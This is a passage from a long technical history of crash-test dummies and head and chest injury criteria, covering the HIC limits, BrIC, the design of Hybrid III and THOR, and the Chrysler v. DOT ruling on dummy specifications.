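In 1998 NHTSA proposed to keep this version. The carmakers' association, the AAMA, asked for a 15-millisecond maximum and a limit of 700, as in the Canadian standard. It pointed out that no specimen in the original fracture data had suffered a fracture or brain damage with an HIC interval longer than 13 milliseconds. This is weak evidence, because drops onto hard surfaces rarely produce long impacts. In the 54 impacts later used to estimate fracture risk, the intervals ranged from 0.9 to 10.1 milliseconds. The AAMA also pointed out, more persuasively, that volunteers restrained by air bags had exceeded an HIC36 of 1,000 without skull fracture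 or brain injury.

NHTSA agreed to the change, and the 2000 rule adopted it. Eppinger and colleagues described the new limit as stricter for short impacts and "equally stringent" for long ones. A constant acceleration provides a simple check:

| Duration of constant acceleration | Highest acceleration with HIC36 of 1,000 | Highest acceleration with HIC15 of 700 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 132 g | 114 g |
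| 10 ms | 100 g | 87 g |
| 15 ms | 85 g | 74 g |
| 25 ms | 69 g | 74 g |
| 36 ms or longer | 60 g | 74 g |

The new limit is stricter for short impacts but more lenient for those longer than about 21 milliseconds. The 60 g pulse that narrowly failed the old test has an HIC15 of only 418, so the agency's claim about long impacts is wrong for pulses of this shape.

Real head impacts seldom produce such a flat pulse. Eppinger and colleagues also tried a pulse shaped like half a sine wave, and found the new limit more lenient only when the pulse lasted longer than about 50 milliseconds. They then compared the two versions in 295 NCAP crash tests. Of these, 260 passed both limits, 18 failed both, 10 failed only the new limit and 7 failed only the old one. In total, 28 tests failed under the new version and 25 under the old.

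The claim that the two limits were equivalent was therefore roughly true of the cars NHTSA had tested. Their HIC15 was typically about two thirds of their HIC36, because the worst part of the impact was short. In a long, constant impact it would be only 42 percent. The limits could stop being equivalent if carmakers designed restraints that held the head at a steady 70 g for 40 milliseconds, which would fail the old test and pass the new one. Whether this would hurt anybody depends on how well people tolerate long impacts. The new limit allows a steady 74 g, just under the 80 g that Patrick recommended, which went well beyond the volunteer data he cited.

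### The same limit for different heads

NHTSA gave the small female and large male dummies the same limit of 700 as the mid-size male, reasoning that head size does not closely follow body size and that the original skulls had come from both sexes. A calculation based on head size alone would have given the small female a limit of 779, but NHTSA thought women's lower bone density might offset the difference, though it had no data comparing the strength of women's and men's skulls.

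The evidence for children was even weaker. Nobody had measured how the strength of brain tissue changes with age, so the AAMA assumed that it changes in the same way as the strength of the Achilles tendon. This gave limits of 570 for the three-year-old dummy and 390 for the one-year-old, which NHTSA adopted. The agency's own simple computer models of children's heads gave 300 to 400 for the three-year-old and 200 to 300 for the one-year-old. Eppinger and colleagues called the results "approximately equivalent", which overstates the agreement, since the AAMA's limit for the one-year-old was at least 30 percent higher than the one from NHTSA's models.

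### How likely is an injury at the limit?

In 1985 Prasad and Mertz used the 54 cadaver head impacts to estimate the risk of skull fracture. The lowest HIC at which a skull had broken was 450, and the highest at which one had survived was 2,351. Fenner and colleagues report their result as a 5 percent risk at an HIC of 700 and a 50 percent risk at 1,450. Hertz reanalysed the same impacts in 1993 with a method that used all the data points, where the earlier method had relied mainly on the two extremes. Her curve gives

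P(fracture) = N[(ln HIC − 6.96352) / 0.84664]

where N is the cumulative normal distribution. At 700 the risk is 31 percent, six times the earlier estimate, and at the old limit of 1,000 it is 47 percent.

A formula in the workshop report gives the risk of a severe head injury, AIS 4 or worse. *The Head AIS 4+ Injury Thresholds for the Elderly Vulnerable Road User*, a 2021 study that reconstructed real accidents, found such injuries at lower HIC values. The workshop report also reproduces thresholds for mild brain injury that King and his colleagues published in 2003.

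| Estimate | Injury | HIC at which half are injured | Risk at an HIC of 700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and Mertz, 1985 | Skull fracture | 1,450 | 5% |
| Hertz, 1993 | Skull fracture | 1,057 | 31% |
| Formula in the workshop report | AIS 4 or worse | 1,430 | 7% |
| Accident reconstructions, 2021 | AIS 4 or worse | 1,082 | Not stated |
| King and colleagues, 2003 | Mild brain injury | 235 | Over 75% |

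Hertz's estimate of fracture risk deserves more weight than the earlier one because it uses the whole sample. But a defect in the sample affects both estimates. When a skull breaks, it gives way, so the head takes longer to stop and its acceleration is lower. A fractured skull can therefore have a lower HIC than an intact one after the same blow. The dummy's head is a padded aluminium shell that cannot break.

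The figure for mild brain injury is the most surprising, since the limit began as a threshold for concussion. In 40 compliance tests of cars from the late 1990s, the average HIC15 was 222 for drivers and 239 for passengers, well below the limit of 700. If King's curve applied to motorists, people in those crashes would have had about an even chance of a mild concussion. That may overstate the danger. Newman's similar estimate, which put the even chance at an HIC of 230, came from only 24 cases in American football, and players don't hit their heads in the same way as belted drivers. Even so, an HIC below 700 is poor evidence that a driver would escape concussion.

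### Rotation

The main objection to HIC is that it is calculated only from the linear acceleration of the head's centre of gravity. If a head spun around that point, the linear acceleration there would be zero, and so would the HIC, however violent the spin.

Sudden rotation strains the brain so much because brain tissue resists compression but changes shape easily. The widespread damage to nerve fibres that researchers found in the pigs is called diffuse axonal injury. Rotation can also tear the veins that carry blood from the brain to the membrane around it. King describes a computer model in which these veins were most likely to tear when a head rotating backwards stopped suddenly, as when a quarterback falls on his back and hits his head on the ground. King notes that linear acceleration can also shear the brain and cause diffuse axonal injury.

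The direction of rotation matters too. At the workshop, the neurosurgeon Thomas Gennarelli presented results from animal experiments with comparable accelerations. All nine animals whose heads rotated forwards or backwards had no diffuse axonal injury or only the mildest grade. Eight of the nine whose heads tilted sideways had the most severe grade. HIC treats all directions alike, even though the cadaver heads used for the Wayne State curve landed on their foreheads.

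HIC remains in use despite this objection partly because blows that accelerate a head strongly in a straight line usually turn it strongly as well. A study of 17 racing crashes, also presented at the workshop, found that HIC was almost always proportional to rotational acceleration. In such crashes, HIC can indicate the danger of rotation without measuring it. But the relationship depends on what the head hits. An air bag that catches one side of the face may turn the head sharply while slowing it gently. Gennarelli told the workshop that as car interiors had become softer, injuries to one spot in the brain had become less common and diffuse injuries more common. If so, HIC has become less suited to the brain injuries that crashes now cause.

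### BrIC and DAMAGE

In the late 1990s NHTSA judged that computer models of the brain were not ready for use in regulation. Its researchers later used such models to develop the brain injury criterion, or BrIC. It uses angular velocity, the speed at which the head turns:

BrIC = √[(ωx/ωxc)² + (ωy/ωyc)² + (ωz/ωzc)²]

Here ωx, ωy and ωz are the highest angular velocities about the three axes of the head, and the values marked c are the corresponding critical velocities. Each axis has its own critical value because the brain tolerates nodding, tilting and turning differently. But the three peaks may occur at different moments, and the formula does not include how long each rotation lasts.

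DAMAGE, short for Diffuse Axonal, Multi-Axis, General Evaluation, does account for timing. It represents the brain as a mass attached to the skull by springs and dampers. Engineers enter the head's rotational acceleration into the system's equations and use the largest movement of the mass to estimate the greatest strain in the brain. A full computer model, which divides the brain into thousands of small pieces, takes much longer to run. *Development of a repetitive traumatic brain injury risk function*, a 2025 study of pedestrian crashes, found that an index derived from DAMAGE matched the strains from a full brain model better than the other measures of head motion tested. This is evidence that DAMAGE approximates the full model well, but the model itself can be inaccurate for living brains.

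A rotational criterion also needs a risk curve. NHTSA had asked for comments on using BrIC alongside HIC15 in US NCAP. *New Risk Curves for NHTSA's Brain Injury Criterion (BrIC)* (Laituri, Henry and colleagues, 2016), a car industry analysis, tested the agency's curves against injuries in real crashes. It used American accident records from 1993 to 2014 for belted, mid-size adult drivers in frontal collisions. Across twelve comparisons, NHTSA's curves predicted injury rates that were on average 9,378 percent too high, or about 95 times the real rates.

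Laituri and colleagues then derived new curves from 4,501 cases involving Navy volunteers, amateur boxers, professional football players, people who had fallen and racing drivers. Their predictions were 67 percent too high on average. Carmakers had an interest in lower estimates of risk, but an error of this size is hard to attribute to bias alone. Averaging percentages exaggerates the error, since a small absolute error becomes a very large percentage when the real injury rate is close to zero. Accident records may also miss undiagnosed mild concussions. The new curves have their own weakness, because only 63 of the 4,501 cases involved a brain injury and most of the people were not in cars.

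The same analysis compared six measures by how well their curves matched the accident records. Rotational acceleration came first and HIC15 second. BrIC came fifth, and rotational velocity, from which BrIC is calculated, came last. This result supports measuring rotation, but not with BrIC. It also helps explain why HIC has been hard to replace, since HIC predicted injuries better in this comparison than BrIC, which was meant to make up for HIC's faults.

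### Where the criteria apply

FMVSS 208 uses HIC15 and has no limit on rotation. According to Fenner and colleagues, the American standards for side impacts, child seats and padding inside the car still used the older version in 2005, with a limit of 1,000 over 36 milliseconds. The star ratings for side impacts did not use HIC then, so a car could earn five stars with a value above 1,000. BrIC and DAMAGE have been more important in research than in American law.

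Helmet makers face a wider range of rules. In 2005, the standard for American football helmets still used Gadd's severity index, while the European motorcycle standard limited HIC to 2,400. A new standard for racing helmets allowed 3,500, though the person who presented it at the workshop said there was no evidence that this limit would reduce injuries or deaths. The Snell Memorial Foundation, which certifies helmets in the United States, limited peak acceleration and did not use HIC. It tested two similar helmets from one manufacturer, one certified to its own standard and the other to the European standard. The Snell-certified helmet exceeded the European HIC limit, and the European-certified helmet failed Snell's harder impact tests. Most people at the workshop agreed that helmet standards should not use HIC.

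## How are dummies built and checked against the human body?

HIC is calculated from the acceleration of a dummy's head, so it depends on the stiffness of that head as well as on the car. Engineers therefore tune each part of a dummy until it responds to a blow roughly as human bodies did in experiments, a likeness they call biofidelity. A dummy must also survive repeated crashes and give nearly the same reading each time, but a change that makes it more human-like can make it more fragile or less consistent.

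### Hybrid III, part by part

The mid-size male Hybrid III is the most widely used dummy in frontal tests, according to Humanetics (2020), the company that now maintains it. General Motors based it on the ATD 502, which it had developed in 1973 under contract to NHTSA. The ATD 502 already had the posture of a person in a car seat and a head designed from biomechanical data. Hybrid III added a new neck, chest and knee covering, with built-in sensors for neck loads and chest compression.

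The dummy's head is an aluminium shell under a soft vinyl skin. As King explains, engineers can adjust the stiffness of the skin until the head responds to a hard surface much as a human head does. The human data came from Hodgson and Thomas, who dropped embalmed cadaver heads onto rigid and padded surfaces and recorded the peak force and acceleration at each drop height.

The dummy's neck is a column of rubber segments and aluminium discs with a steel cable through the middle. General Motors wanted the head to rotate by a realistic amount for a given bending moment at the base of the skull. Its targets came largely from experiments by Mertz and Patrick, in which Patrick was the only volunteer in the hardest tests. He felt pain when his neck bent forwards under 59.4 newton-metres, and at 87.8 newton-metres he felt immediate pain and lasting soreness. Four test subjects in a later study responded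 within the range that Mertz and Patrick had set, which is useful support, though the group was very small.

In Hybrid III's chest, six steel ribs lined with damping material connect the breastbone to a rigid steel spine. General Motors tuned the ribs to match Kroell's tests, in which a flat disc struck cadavers in the middle of the chest. The dummy's chest can compress by only slightly more than 76 millimetres. In King's summary of the cadaver data, 76 millimetres corresponds to a serious injury (AIS 3) and 92 to a severe one (AIS 4). Hybrid III can therefore indicate a serious chest injury but can't distinguish it from a more severe one.

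A seat belt also loads the chest differently from a disc. King cites static tests on volunteers in which the breastbone's stiffness was 17.5 to 26.3 newtons per millimetre of compression under a belt, but 8.8 to 17.5 under a disc. In faster belt tests, stiffness averaged about 138 newtons per millimetre at the breastbone, 123 at the seventh rib and 200 at the collarbone. A dummy with the right stiffness under a disc may therefore have the wrong stiffness under a belt, and one sensor behind the breastbone cannot measure how compression varies across the ribs.

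A curved rubber section below the rigid upper spine gives the dummy a driver's slouch. General Motors also tuned the knee padding to match human data, because the knee often strikes the dashboard and the padding's stiffness affects the force that the load cell in the thigh records.

In *Hybrid III*, Foster, Kortge and Wolanin (1977) compared the new dummy's head, neck, chest and knees with data from cadavers and a few volunteers. All were significantly closer to the human data than those of the dummy that US regulations then specified. In sled tests, three prototypes were as consistent from run to run as the older dummy, and agreed better with one another than the older dummies did. This is good evidence that Hybrid III was an improvement, although it came from three prototypes and not from dummies made in different factories over many years.

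### Turning scattered human data into a target

Cadavers respond differently to the same impact, so researchers combine the test results into a response corridor, a band within which the dummy's response should fall.

Researchers first choose tests with the same striker, speed and point of impact. They scale each result to the size of the person the dummy represents, because a heavier body resists a given blow with more force. They then line up the curves and calculate the average and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, at each point. The corridor commonly runs from one standard deviation below the average to one above it. In some older work, researchers instead drew boundaries around most of the curves.

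Suppose that five cadavers resist a striker with 2.6, 3.0, 3.3, 3.7 and 4.4 kilonewtons when their chests have compressed by 30 millimetres. The average is 3.4 kilonewtons and the standard deviation is about 0.7, so a corridor of one standard deviation either side of the average runs from 2.7 to 4.1 kilonewtons. Two of the five cadavers fall outside it. A dummy inside the corridor is close to the sample average but may be a poor model of many individuals.

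The width of the corridor also depends on the quality of the experiments. If the researchers struck some bodies slightly off centre, their results would scatter more and the corridor would widen, so a less humanlike dummy could pass.

The choice of experiments can matter even more. King reports that embalmed chests had a static stiffness of 32 to 70 newtons per millimetre, while an unembalmed chest had only 6 to 11. The data for side impacts conflict as well:

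| Side-impact experiment on cadavers | Initial or dynamic chest stiffness |
|---|---|
| 10 kg striker at 6.1 m/s | 274 to 438 N/mm |
| Bodies dropped on their sides | 97 to 255 N/mm |
| Corridors from a 23.4 kg striker hitting at an angle | 100 to 140 N/mm |

A dummy chest with a stiffness of 120 newtons per millimetre would fit the last two sets of data, but would be less than half as stiff as the softest chest in the first set. The experiments differed in the speed, direction and mass of the striker, so their results do not necessarily conflict. But a designer has to decide which experiment best represents a car door striking a person.

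For the neck, designers must also choose between data from living volunteers and data from cadavers. In frontal sled runs, the heads of the naval volunteers and the cadavers followed similar paths, but the cadavers' heads rotated further. A computer model that King describes reproduced the volunteers' movements only when it included active muscles that tightened after a delay. A dummy has no such muscles, so passive parts in its neck have to approximate their average effect.

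### Scoring biofidelity

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has a method for rating side-impact dummies from 0 to 10. It specifies impacts to the head, neck, shoulder, chest, abdomen and pelvis, and sets a corridor, or acceptable range, for each response. A response scores 10 if it falls within the corridor, 5 if it misses by no more than the corridor's width, and 0 if it misses by more. The method then combines the scores using weights based on experts' views of each test's importance and the quality of its data.

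In the five-cadaver example, the corridor is 1.4 kilonewtons wide. A dummy reading of 4.0 kilonewtons would score 10, while readings of 4.2 and 5.4 would both score 5. These steps make the rating easy to apply but crude, since a small change in the reading can halve the score while a much larger one can leave it unchanged. Because the overall rating is an average, a high score for the pelvis can also hide a low score for the chest.

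NHTSA's ranking method avoids the steps. It measures how far the dummy's curve lies from the average human curve, and divides this by the spread of the human results. In simplified form,

biofidelity score = √(dummy's squared distance from the human average / squared human spread)

with both quantities added up over the whole response. Lower scores are better. A score of 1 means that the dummy typically lies one standard deviation from the human average, about as far as an ordinary cadaver would. At the single point in the example, a dummy reading of 4.2 scores about 1.2 and one of 5.4 about 2.9, so the method separates two results that ISO's treats as equal.

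Under both methods, a dummy gets a better score when the human data are more scattered, because scatter widens ISO's corridor and increases the denominator in NHTSA's calculation. A score therefore shows how well a dummy matches a particular set of experiments, and its meaning depends on the size and quality of that set.

### Getting the same answer twice

Even a biofidelic dummy is of little use to a regulator if its readings vary for the same car. Repeatability is how closely results agree when one dummy is tested several times in the same laboratory under similar conditions. Reproducibility is how closely results agree between different dummies built to the same specification and tested in different laboratories.

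Engineers usually express both with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the average. If five identical sled tests compress a dummy's chest by 48, 49, 50, 51 and 52 millimetres, the average is 50, the standard deviation is 1.6 and the coefficient is 3.2 percent. Engineers commonly regard up to 5 percent as good and more than 10 percent as poor. They prefer sled tests to car crashes for these measurements because the cars also differ from each other.

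A dummy's coefficient of variation matters to a carmaker because the legal limit is fixed. Suppose a car compresses the mid-size male's chest by 60 millimetres on average, against the FMVSS 208 limit of 63. If the readings follow a normal distribution with a coefficient of 5 percent, about one test in six will exceed the limit. At 10 percent, about three in ten will. To keep the chance of failure near 2 percent, the carmaker would have to aim for an average of about 57 millimetres with the more consistent dummy and 52 or 53 with the less consistent one. An inconsistent dummy therefore makes the standard stricter in practice, without any evidence that occupants need the extra protection.

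Detailed drawings help make dummies alike, but they are not always enough. *49 C.F.R. Subpart E—Hybrid III Test Dummy* defines the mid-size male dummy by a package of specifications that includes a 16-page parts list and General Motors' drawings. NHTSA's *Anthropomorphic Test Devices, HIII 5TH Percentile Female Test Dummy; Incorporation by Reference* revised the specification for the small female Hybrid III's chest jacket because the jackets in use did not match it. The agency also wanted to keep variation between manufacturers' jackets low.

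Laboratories check each dummy with qualification tests, which are standard impacts with a range of acceptable results. For the mid-size Hybrid III, technicians drop the head 376 millimetres onto a steel plate, and its peak acceleration must be between 225 and 275 g. If the peak is outside that range, the laboratory may not use the head in a compliance test until the fault is corrected.

This range allows some variation in HIC. When heads strike a surface at the same speed and produce pulses of the same shape, HIC rises with the peak acceleration to the power 1.5, so a head at the top of the range would have an HIC about 35 percent higher than one at the bottom. The difference should be much smaller when the heads strike an air bag, because the bag is far softer than either head's skin.

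A qualification test compares a dummy's response with the response expected of its design. It does not establish biofidelity, because a perfectly built dummy would pass even if its design were unrealistic.

### Why side-impact dummies diverged

Before WorldSID, the United States and Europe used different side-impact dummies, designed around different ideas of what injures a chest. King lists three competing measurements, each associated with its own dummy.

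The American measurement was the thoracic trauma index (TTI), which combines the peak sideways accelerations of a rib and the lower spine. For cadaver tests, its formula was

TTI = 1.4 × age + 0.5 × (rib acceleration + spine acceleration) × mass / standard mass

where the standard mass is that of a mid-size man. The age term reflects the greater fragility of older bodies. Each additional decade adds 14 to the index, as much as an extra 28 g at the rib of a mid-size man.

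Other researchers preferred either compression or the viscous criterion, which multiplies the speed of the chest wall by the chest's compression at each instant. If the wall is moving inwards at 4 metres a second when the chest has lost a quarter of its width, the viscous criterion is 1 metre a second. From cadaver tests, Viano estimated a 25 percent risk of injury when this value reached 1.5. In a later series of 17 tests, values above 1 led to severe or critical injuries. Both results suggest that the criterion is related to injury, but they point to different safe limits.

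A dummy needs ribs that compress realistically if it is built to measure compression, but not if it is built to measure acceleration. A carmaker selling in both markets therefore had to design for two dummies, and the doors and padding that did best with one could differ from those that did best with the other. King thought that choosing a dummy was a bigger problem than choosing a criterion, and that international negotiators would have to agree on one of each.

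WorldSID was meant to be a common dummy. An ISO task group with members from the Americas, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region oversaw its design. The mid-size male has six ribs on the struck side, compared with three in the European ES-2 family: one at the shoulder, three at the chest and two at the abdomen. The ribs are made of a nickel-titanium alloy that springs back after large deformations, and sensors measure the compression of each. WorldSID scores higher on ISO's scale than the European and American dummies it was meant to replace. This is good evidence that it matches ISO's corridors better, but ISO both oversaw the design and wrote the rating, so the designers knew which tests the dummy had to match.

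### What THOR adds

NHTSA began research on a successor to Hybrid III because restraints had changed. Modern belts tighten at the start of a crash and then let out webbing to limit the force on the chest, and air bags can inflate in stages. Engineers who want to adjust these systems need to know where on the body the loads fall. The main differences between the two mid-size dummies are:

| Part | Hybrid III | THOR |
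|---|---|---|
| Neck | One path for all loads | Central column with separate front and rear cables |
| Chest compression | One point, in one direction | Four points, in three dimensions |
| Upper spine | Rigid | Flexible joint |
| Abdomen | No standard compression measurement | Two points, in three dimensions |
| Hip | No load cell in the socket | Load cell in the socket |

NHTSA's *Anthropomorphic Test Devices; THOR 50th Percentile Adult Male Test Dummy* (2023), a proposal to add THOR to the US regulations on dummies, explains why the dummy's neck measures bone and muscle loads separately. The neck's central column represents bones and ligaments, its cables represent muscles, and each has its own load cells. Most neck injuries of AIS 2 or worse in car crashes are fractures, so researchers want to know the load on the bones. A neck with a single load path can measure only the combined force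 from muscles and bones.

THOR's neck also reproduces head lag. When a belt stops a volunteer's torso, his head at first moves forwards without turning much while the neck beneath it tilts, and then the head turns to catch up. THOR's head can turn fairly freely at the start, which lets it follow the same sequence.

THOR's ribs slope downwards like a person's. Two sensors in the upper chest and two in the lower each track a point on the ribs in three dimensions. If a belt pushes the lower ribs on one side in by 50 millimetres but the breastbone by only 30, Hybrid III's sensor records 30 millimetres. THOR can record the 50 millimetres and where on the chest it occurred.

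Flexible joints in the chest and lower back let the spine bend. Technicians can also adjust its posture in steps of three degrees, from erect to a position officially called "super slouched".

THOR's dimensions come from a University of Michigan study of people in car seats. Its total mass is 77.4 kilograms, against a target of 76.6, and NHTSA considers its size and mass consistent with the study. Individual parts match less closely. The neck weighs 2.4 kilograms instead of about 1, each upper leg weighs 5.6 instead of 8.6, and the pelvis weighs 15.2 instead of 11.4. Some of these differences may come from where designers divide one body part from the next, but that is unlikely to explain the neck, which has to hold a lot of metal and instruments.

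NHTSA reports that THOR agreed with human response corridors in a wide range of tests of both individual parts and the whole dummy. The agency tentatively concluded that the dummy was biofidelic, consistent and durable enough for regulation.

### When likeness conflicts with durability and consistency

The shoulder shows how hard it can be to make a dummy both durable and humanlike. An earlier THOR shoulder could not move as far as a human one, so researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden designed a replacement with a more realistic collarbone and shoulder blade. After sled tests, they strengthened a joint and reduced the shoulder's forward and upward movement. In tests of this second version, the joint at the end of the collarbone deformed and there was hard contact in the upper arm joint. The third version used sturdier joints, including one based on Hybrid III's. It survived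 the same tests undamaged, with chest compression and torso motion similar to those of the earlier versions.

Even so, the new shoulder may have caused another problem. In Transport Canada's crash tests, the shoulder belt slid towards THOR's neck and became trapped in the gap beside it in 33 of 45 offset tests, in which only part of the car's front hits the barrier, but in only 2 of 13 full-width tests. When the belt slipped, neck forces were higher and two parts of the chest compressed more. Humanetics found that a stiffer plastic collar prevented the slippage. NHTSA responded that the movement did not appear to affect measurements related to injury criteria, and asked for more data. That is hard to reconcile with the Canadian results, since chest compression is an injury criterion, though the tests with and without slippage may have differed in other ways.

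A similar dispute arose over a part that limits the downward movement of the ribs. Some dummies had trouble meeting Euro NCAP's qualification requirements for the upper chest, so Humanetics proposed shortening the part. NHTSA, whose own dummies had passed its tests, declined the change and warned that it might first have to check whether the new part altered the dummy's biofidelity or the basis of its injury criteria. Even a small change meant to make dummies more consistent can therefore weaken the link between a dummy and the cadaver tests used to interpret its measurements.

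More sensors also mean more parts that can fail. The chest sensors specified in THOR's drawings, which replaced two earlier types, are telescoping rods that estimate their length from the infrared light passing through them. Carmakers complained that the rods often needed repair or replacement. NHTSA saw the voltage of all the rods in a dummy drop suddenly at the same time. It attributed the drops to electrical noise, because real compression would not look the same at every rod. Filtering and processing removed the visible errors. The agency also tested a mechanical alternative that works like a pair of scissors and did not show the same noise. Its chest readings were similar, although abdominal readings may have differed in some sled tests.

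The durability results depend on the test. Two mid-size THORs came through a series of unbelted barrier crashes with no broken parts. But according to NHTSA's *Progress with THOR-05F, WorldSID-05F, and Female Crash Safety Research* (2026), the small female version needed a redesign after its chest sensors broke and data were lost in rear-seat sled tests. Designers of rear-impact dummies also have to balance realism against consistent results. BioRID, which Chalmers developed, has 24 artificial vertebrae so that its neck moves realistically, but MotorwayAmerica's *GM crash tests focus on rear impacts* (2012) noted that it still had to deliver repeatable and reproducible results to gain acceptance.

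### Does THOR predict injuries better?

The best argument for THOR's extra chest sensors comes from tests on human bodies. Kuppa and Eppinger analysed 71 subjects in various restraints and crash severities, and found that chest compression measured at several places predicted injury better than a single measurement. Because these measurements came from people, the finding applies to THOR only if its chest compresses in the same places and by similar amounts as a person's.

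NHTSA also cites a 2014 sled study that tested Hybrid III and THOR with different restraints and crash severities. THOR's readings distinguished better between the conditions, which helps an engineer choose between two belts. But a dummy could respond strongly to a change that makes little difference to people, so only comparison with human injuries can show whether it ranks the belts correctly.

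Another study used THOR to test an air bag with three inflated chambers, designed to catch the occupant earlier and limit head rotation. The air bag lowered the risk of brain injury calculated with BrIC, but BrIC's original risk curves greatly overestimated injuries when Laituri and colleagues compared them with real crashes. An error in the risk formula can make the calculated risk misleading even when THOR measures head rotation well.

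In 2018, researchers working for the European Commission predicted that cars meeting a frontal crash standard based on the THOR dummy would be 6 percent more effective at preventing serious injuries than cars meeting the existing standard, at an initial cost of 16 euros for each car that needed changes. The proposed standard would also have lowered the injury limits, so the prediction does not isolate the effect of a better dummy.

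The case for THOR is therefore strongest for belted occupants' chests, where injuries can occur away from the breastbone and Hybrid III has only one sensor. The case is weaker for injury prediction in general, because each added measurement needs its own injury risk function and some users leave out parts of the design. Euro NCAP, for example, already rates cars with THOR but fits it with Hybrid III's lower legs, so its ratings do not use the extra measurements THOR's own legs can provide. A direct test would compare both dummies' predictions with the injuries of people in similar real crashes, as Laituri and colleagues did for the head.

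## How did dummies become legal measuring instruments?

American carmakers risk fines and a ban on sales if their cars fail a dummy test, so they need to know exactly which dummy NHTSA will use. A court rejected the agency's first attempt to define one in 1972. That ruling led to the system of drawings and checks that the United States still uses, and is one reason better dummies take so long to enter American law.

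### The dummy in the 1971 standard

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 requires every standard to be practicable, to meet the need for safety and to be "stated in objective terms". In March 1971 NHTSA issued a version of FMVSS 208 that would have required passive restraints in all new cars by August 1975. Passive restraints, such as air bags, protect people without any action on their part. NHTSA wanted them because few people wore belts. According to the record before the Sixth Circuit, 20 to 30 percent used lap belts and 1 to 5 percent used the combined lap and shoulder belt.

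A car would pass or fail on the readings from a dummy's head, chest and upper legs. To define the dummy, NHTSA relied on J963, a recommended practice of the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) that covered its size, shape, mass and movement in general terms. J963 specified a head "geometrically similar to the human head", with a pliable covering and a cavity for instruments, but not how thick the covering should be or how it should behave in an impact.

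NHTSA knew of this weakness. When it proposed J963, it warned that the specifications might not give fully reproducible results but called them the most complete set available. In October 1971 it conceded that they did not completely define the characteristics that could affect a crash test. The SAE subcommittee responsible for J963 had said in May that the document described a research tool and could serve only as a guide. A federal laboratory that later became part of NHTSA reached a similar conclusion in September.

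To reassure carmakers, NHTSA promised to disregard a car's failure in the agency's own test if it found that differences between the dummies were the cause, provided the manufacturer had already tested the car properly with dummies that met J963 and the car had passed.

### Chrysler v. Department of Transportation

Chrysler, Jeep, American Motors, Ford and an association of importers challenged the standard in court and lost most of their arguments. They claimed, for example, that NHTSA could require only existing technology, but the judges held that Congress had wanted the agency to push the industry into developing new technology. The judges also found enough evidence to support NHTSA's preference for passive restraints over belts.

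The Sixth Circuit sided with the carmakers on the dummy. It held that an objective test must be capable of giving identical results when the conditions are exactly the same. A rational procedure must be able to settle whether a car complies, and the answer must come from instruments rather than anyone's opinion. The judges took this definition from the Center for Auto Safety, an outside group that had criticized J963 while NHTSA was writing the standard. In court, the Center argued that striking down the standard because of the dummy would let "the tail wag the dog".

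J963 did not meet the definition in at least three ways. It allowed the neck to be anything from very stiff to very flexible, which changed the forces on the head. It specified the chest's construction so loosely that two compliant dummies could record very different decelerations. It also allowed heads to differ in ways that affected the accelerometers inside them.

Differences in head acceleration mattered especially because the head limit of 1,000 applied to a score from a formula that raises acceleration to the power 2.5. If one company's dummy recorded accelerations 20 percent higher than another's in the same crash, its score would be 58 percent higher. A car that scored 700 with one dummy would score about 1,100 with the other and fail. The manufacturer could face a penalty of up to $1,000 a car, capped at $400,000, and a court order against selling the model.

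The judges called NHTSA's promise "illusory". It replaced a measurement with as many as three subjective judgments by the agency, including whether the dummies had caused the difference in results. The judges also rejected the argument that better specifications would come later. They held that NHTSA could make carmakers develop a new safety device, but not the device for testing it at the same time.

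The court struck out the paragraph that specified the dummy and upheld everything that did not depend on it. It ordered NHTSA to write an objective specification for the dummy and then give carmakers a reasonable time before requiring passive restraints.

The carmakers had also argued that the dummy poorly predicted how people respond to a crash, but the judges chose not to decide this. Their definition of objectivity covers only whether a test gives consistent results, so an unrealistic dummy could satisfy it. The D.C. Circuit's *Pacific Legal Foundation v. Department of Transportation* (1979), a later ruling on passive restraints, summarizes *Chrysler* as also finding that the dummies failed to replicate several human characteristics. This misreading makes the legal test look more demanding than it was.

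### Judge Miller's dissent

Judge William Miller agreed with most of the ruling but thought that his colleagues had misread the Act on this point. He noted that the Act mentions safety standards and methods of testing for compliance separately, and requires only the standards to be objective. He took "objective" to mean measurable. A limit of 60 g on the chest is measurable, so he considered the standard valid even though the dummy needed more work.

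Miller thought NHTSA only had to publish the full specifications a reasonable time before the deadline. Until then, carmakers could help improve the dummy while they developed the air bag. He pointed out that Congress had rejected an industry amendment that would have tied test methods to techniques that were available or soon would be. He feared the majority's approach would indefinitely postpone a device that could save many lives.

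The majority had a practical reason for its view, since an engineer who doesn't know how stiff the dummy's neck will be cannot tell whether an air bag will pass. Miller answered that compliance testing exists to check a finished product, and that the government had no duty to supply carmakers with a research tool. His reading of the Act is fair, but it would have left companies to spend heavily on designs that might fail once the dummy changed.

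### The Ford case and the first Part 572 dummy

A second case, the Sixth Circuit's *Ford Motor Company v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1973), concerned the only option for cars made from August 1973 that the *Chrysler* decision had not postponed. This was a belt system with an ignition interlock, which kept the engine from starting until the people in the front had fastened their belts. NHTSA also required the belts for the driver and right front passenger to keep the dummy's readings within the injury limits.

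Both sides accepted that *Chrysler* decided the main question. Ford wanted the judges to send the whole option back to NHTSA, because without the dummy the option included no test for those belts. The judges kept the interlock and held that the belts had to meet Standard 209, an older seat belt standard that covered the webbing's width, strength, stretch, colourfastness and resistance to micro-organisms. NHTSA could use it to check a belt's strength, but not how hard the belt would press on somebody's chest in a crash.

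The Sixth Circuit also reasoned that the injury limits could be called invalid because the dummy was invalid. On that reasoning, a limit of 60 g has no legal force unless the dummy chest used to measure it is defined.

NHTSA now had a strong reason to finish the dummy quickly. Transportation Secretary Claude Brinegar wrote to Senator Warren Magnuson that the *Chrysler* decision had made the dummy the agency's principal focus in its work on FMVSS 208. NHTSA proposed to use a new dummy specification first for passive restraints that carmakers fitted voluntarily. This would let General Motors go ahead with plans to build up to 100,000 cars with air bags in the 1974 model year.

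The new specification appeared on 1 August 1973, about eight months after the ruling. According to a paper by Rhule, NHTSA created Part 572 of the federal regulations to hold the specifications of dummies and similar devices. The first dummy in it was the mid-size male Hybrid II. *49 C.F.R. Part 572* describes the Hybrid II's components in about 250 items, far more than the few general requirements in J963.

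Miller's approach would probably have worked for the 1975 deadline, since the specification was ready two years earlier. It would have worked badly for 15 August 1973, when every option in the standard was due to depend on dummy readings, because carmakers would have had only two weeks with the final specification. Without the court's order, NHTSA might also have taken longer to write it.

### Did the ruling delay air bags?

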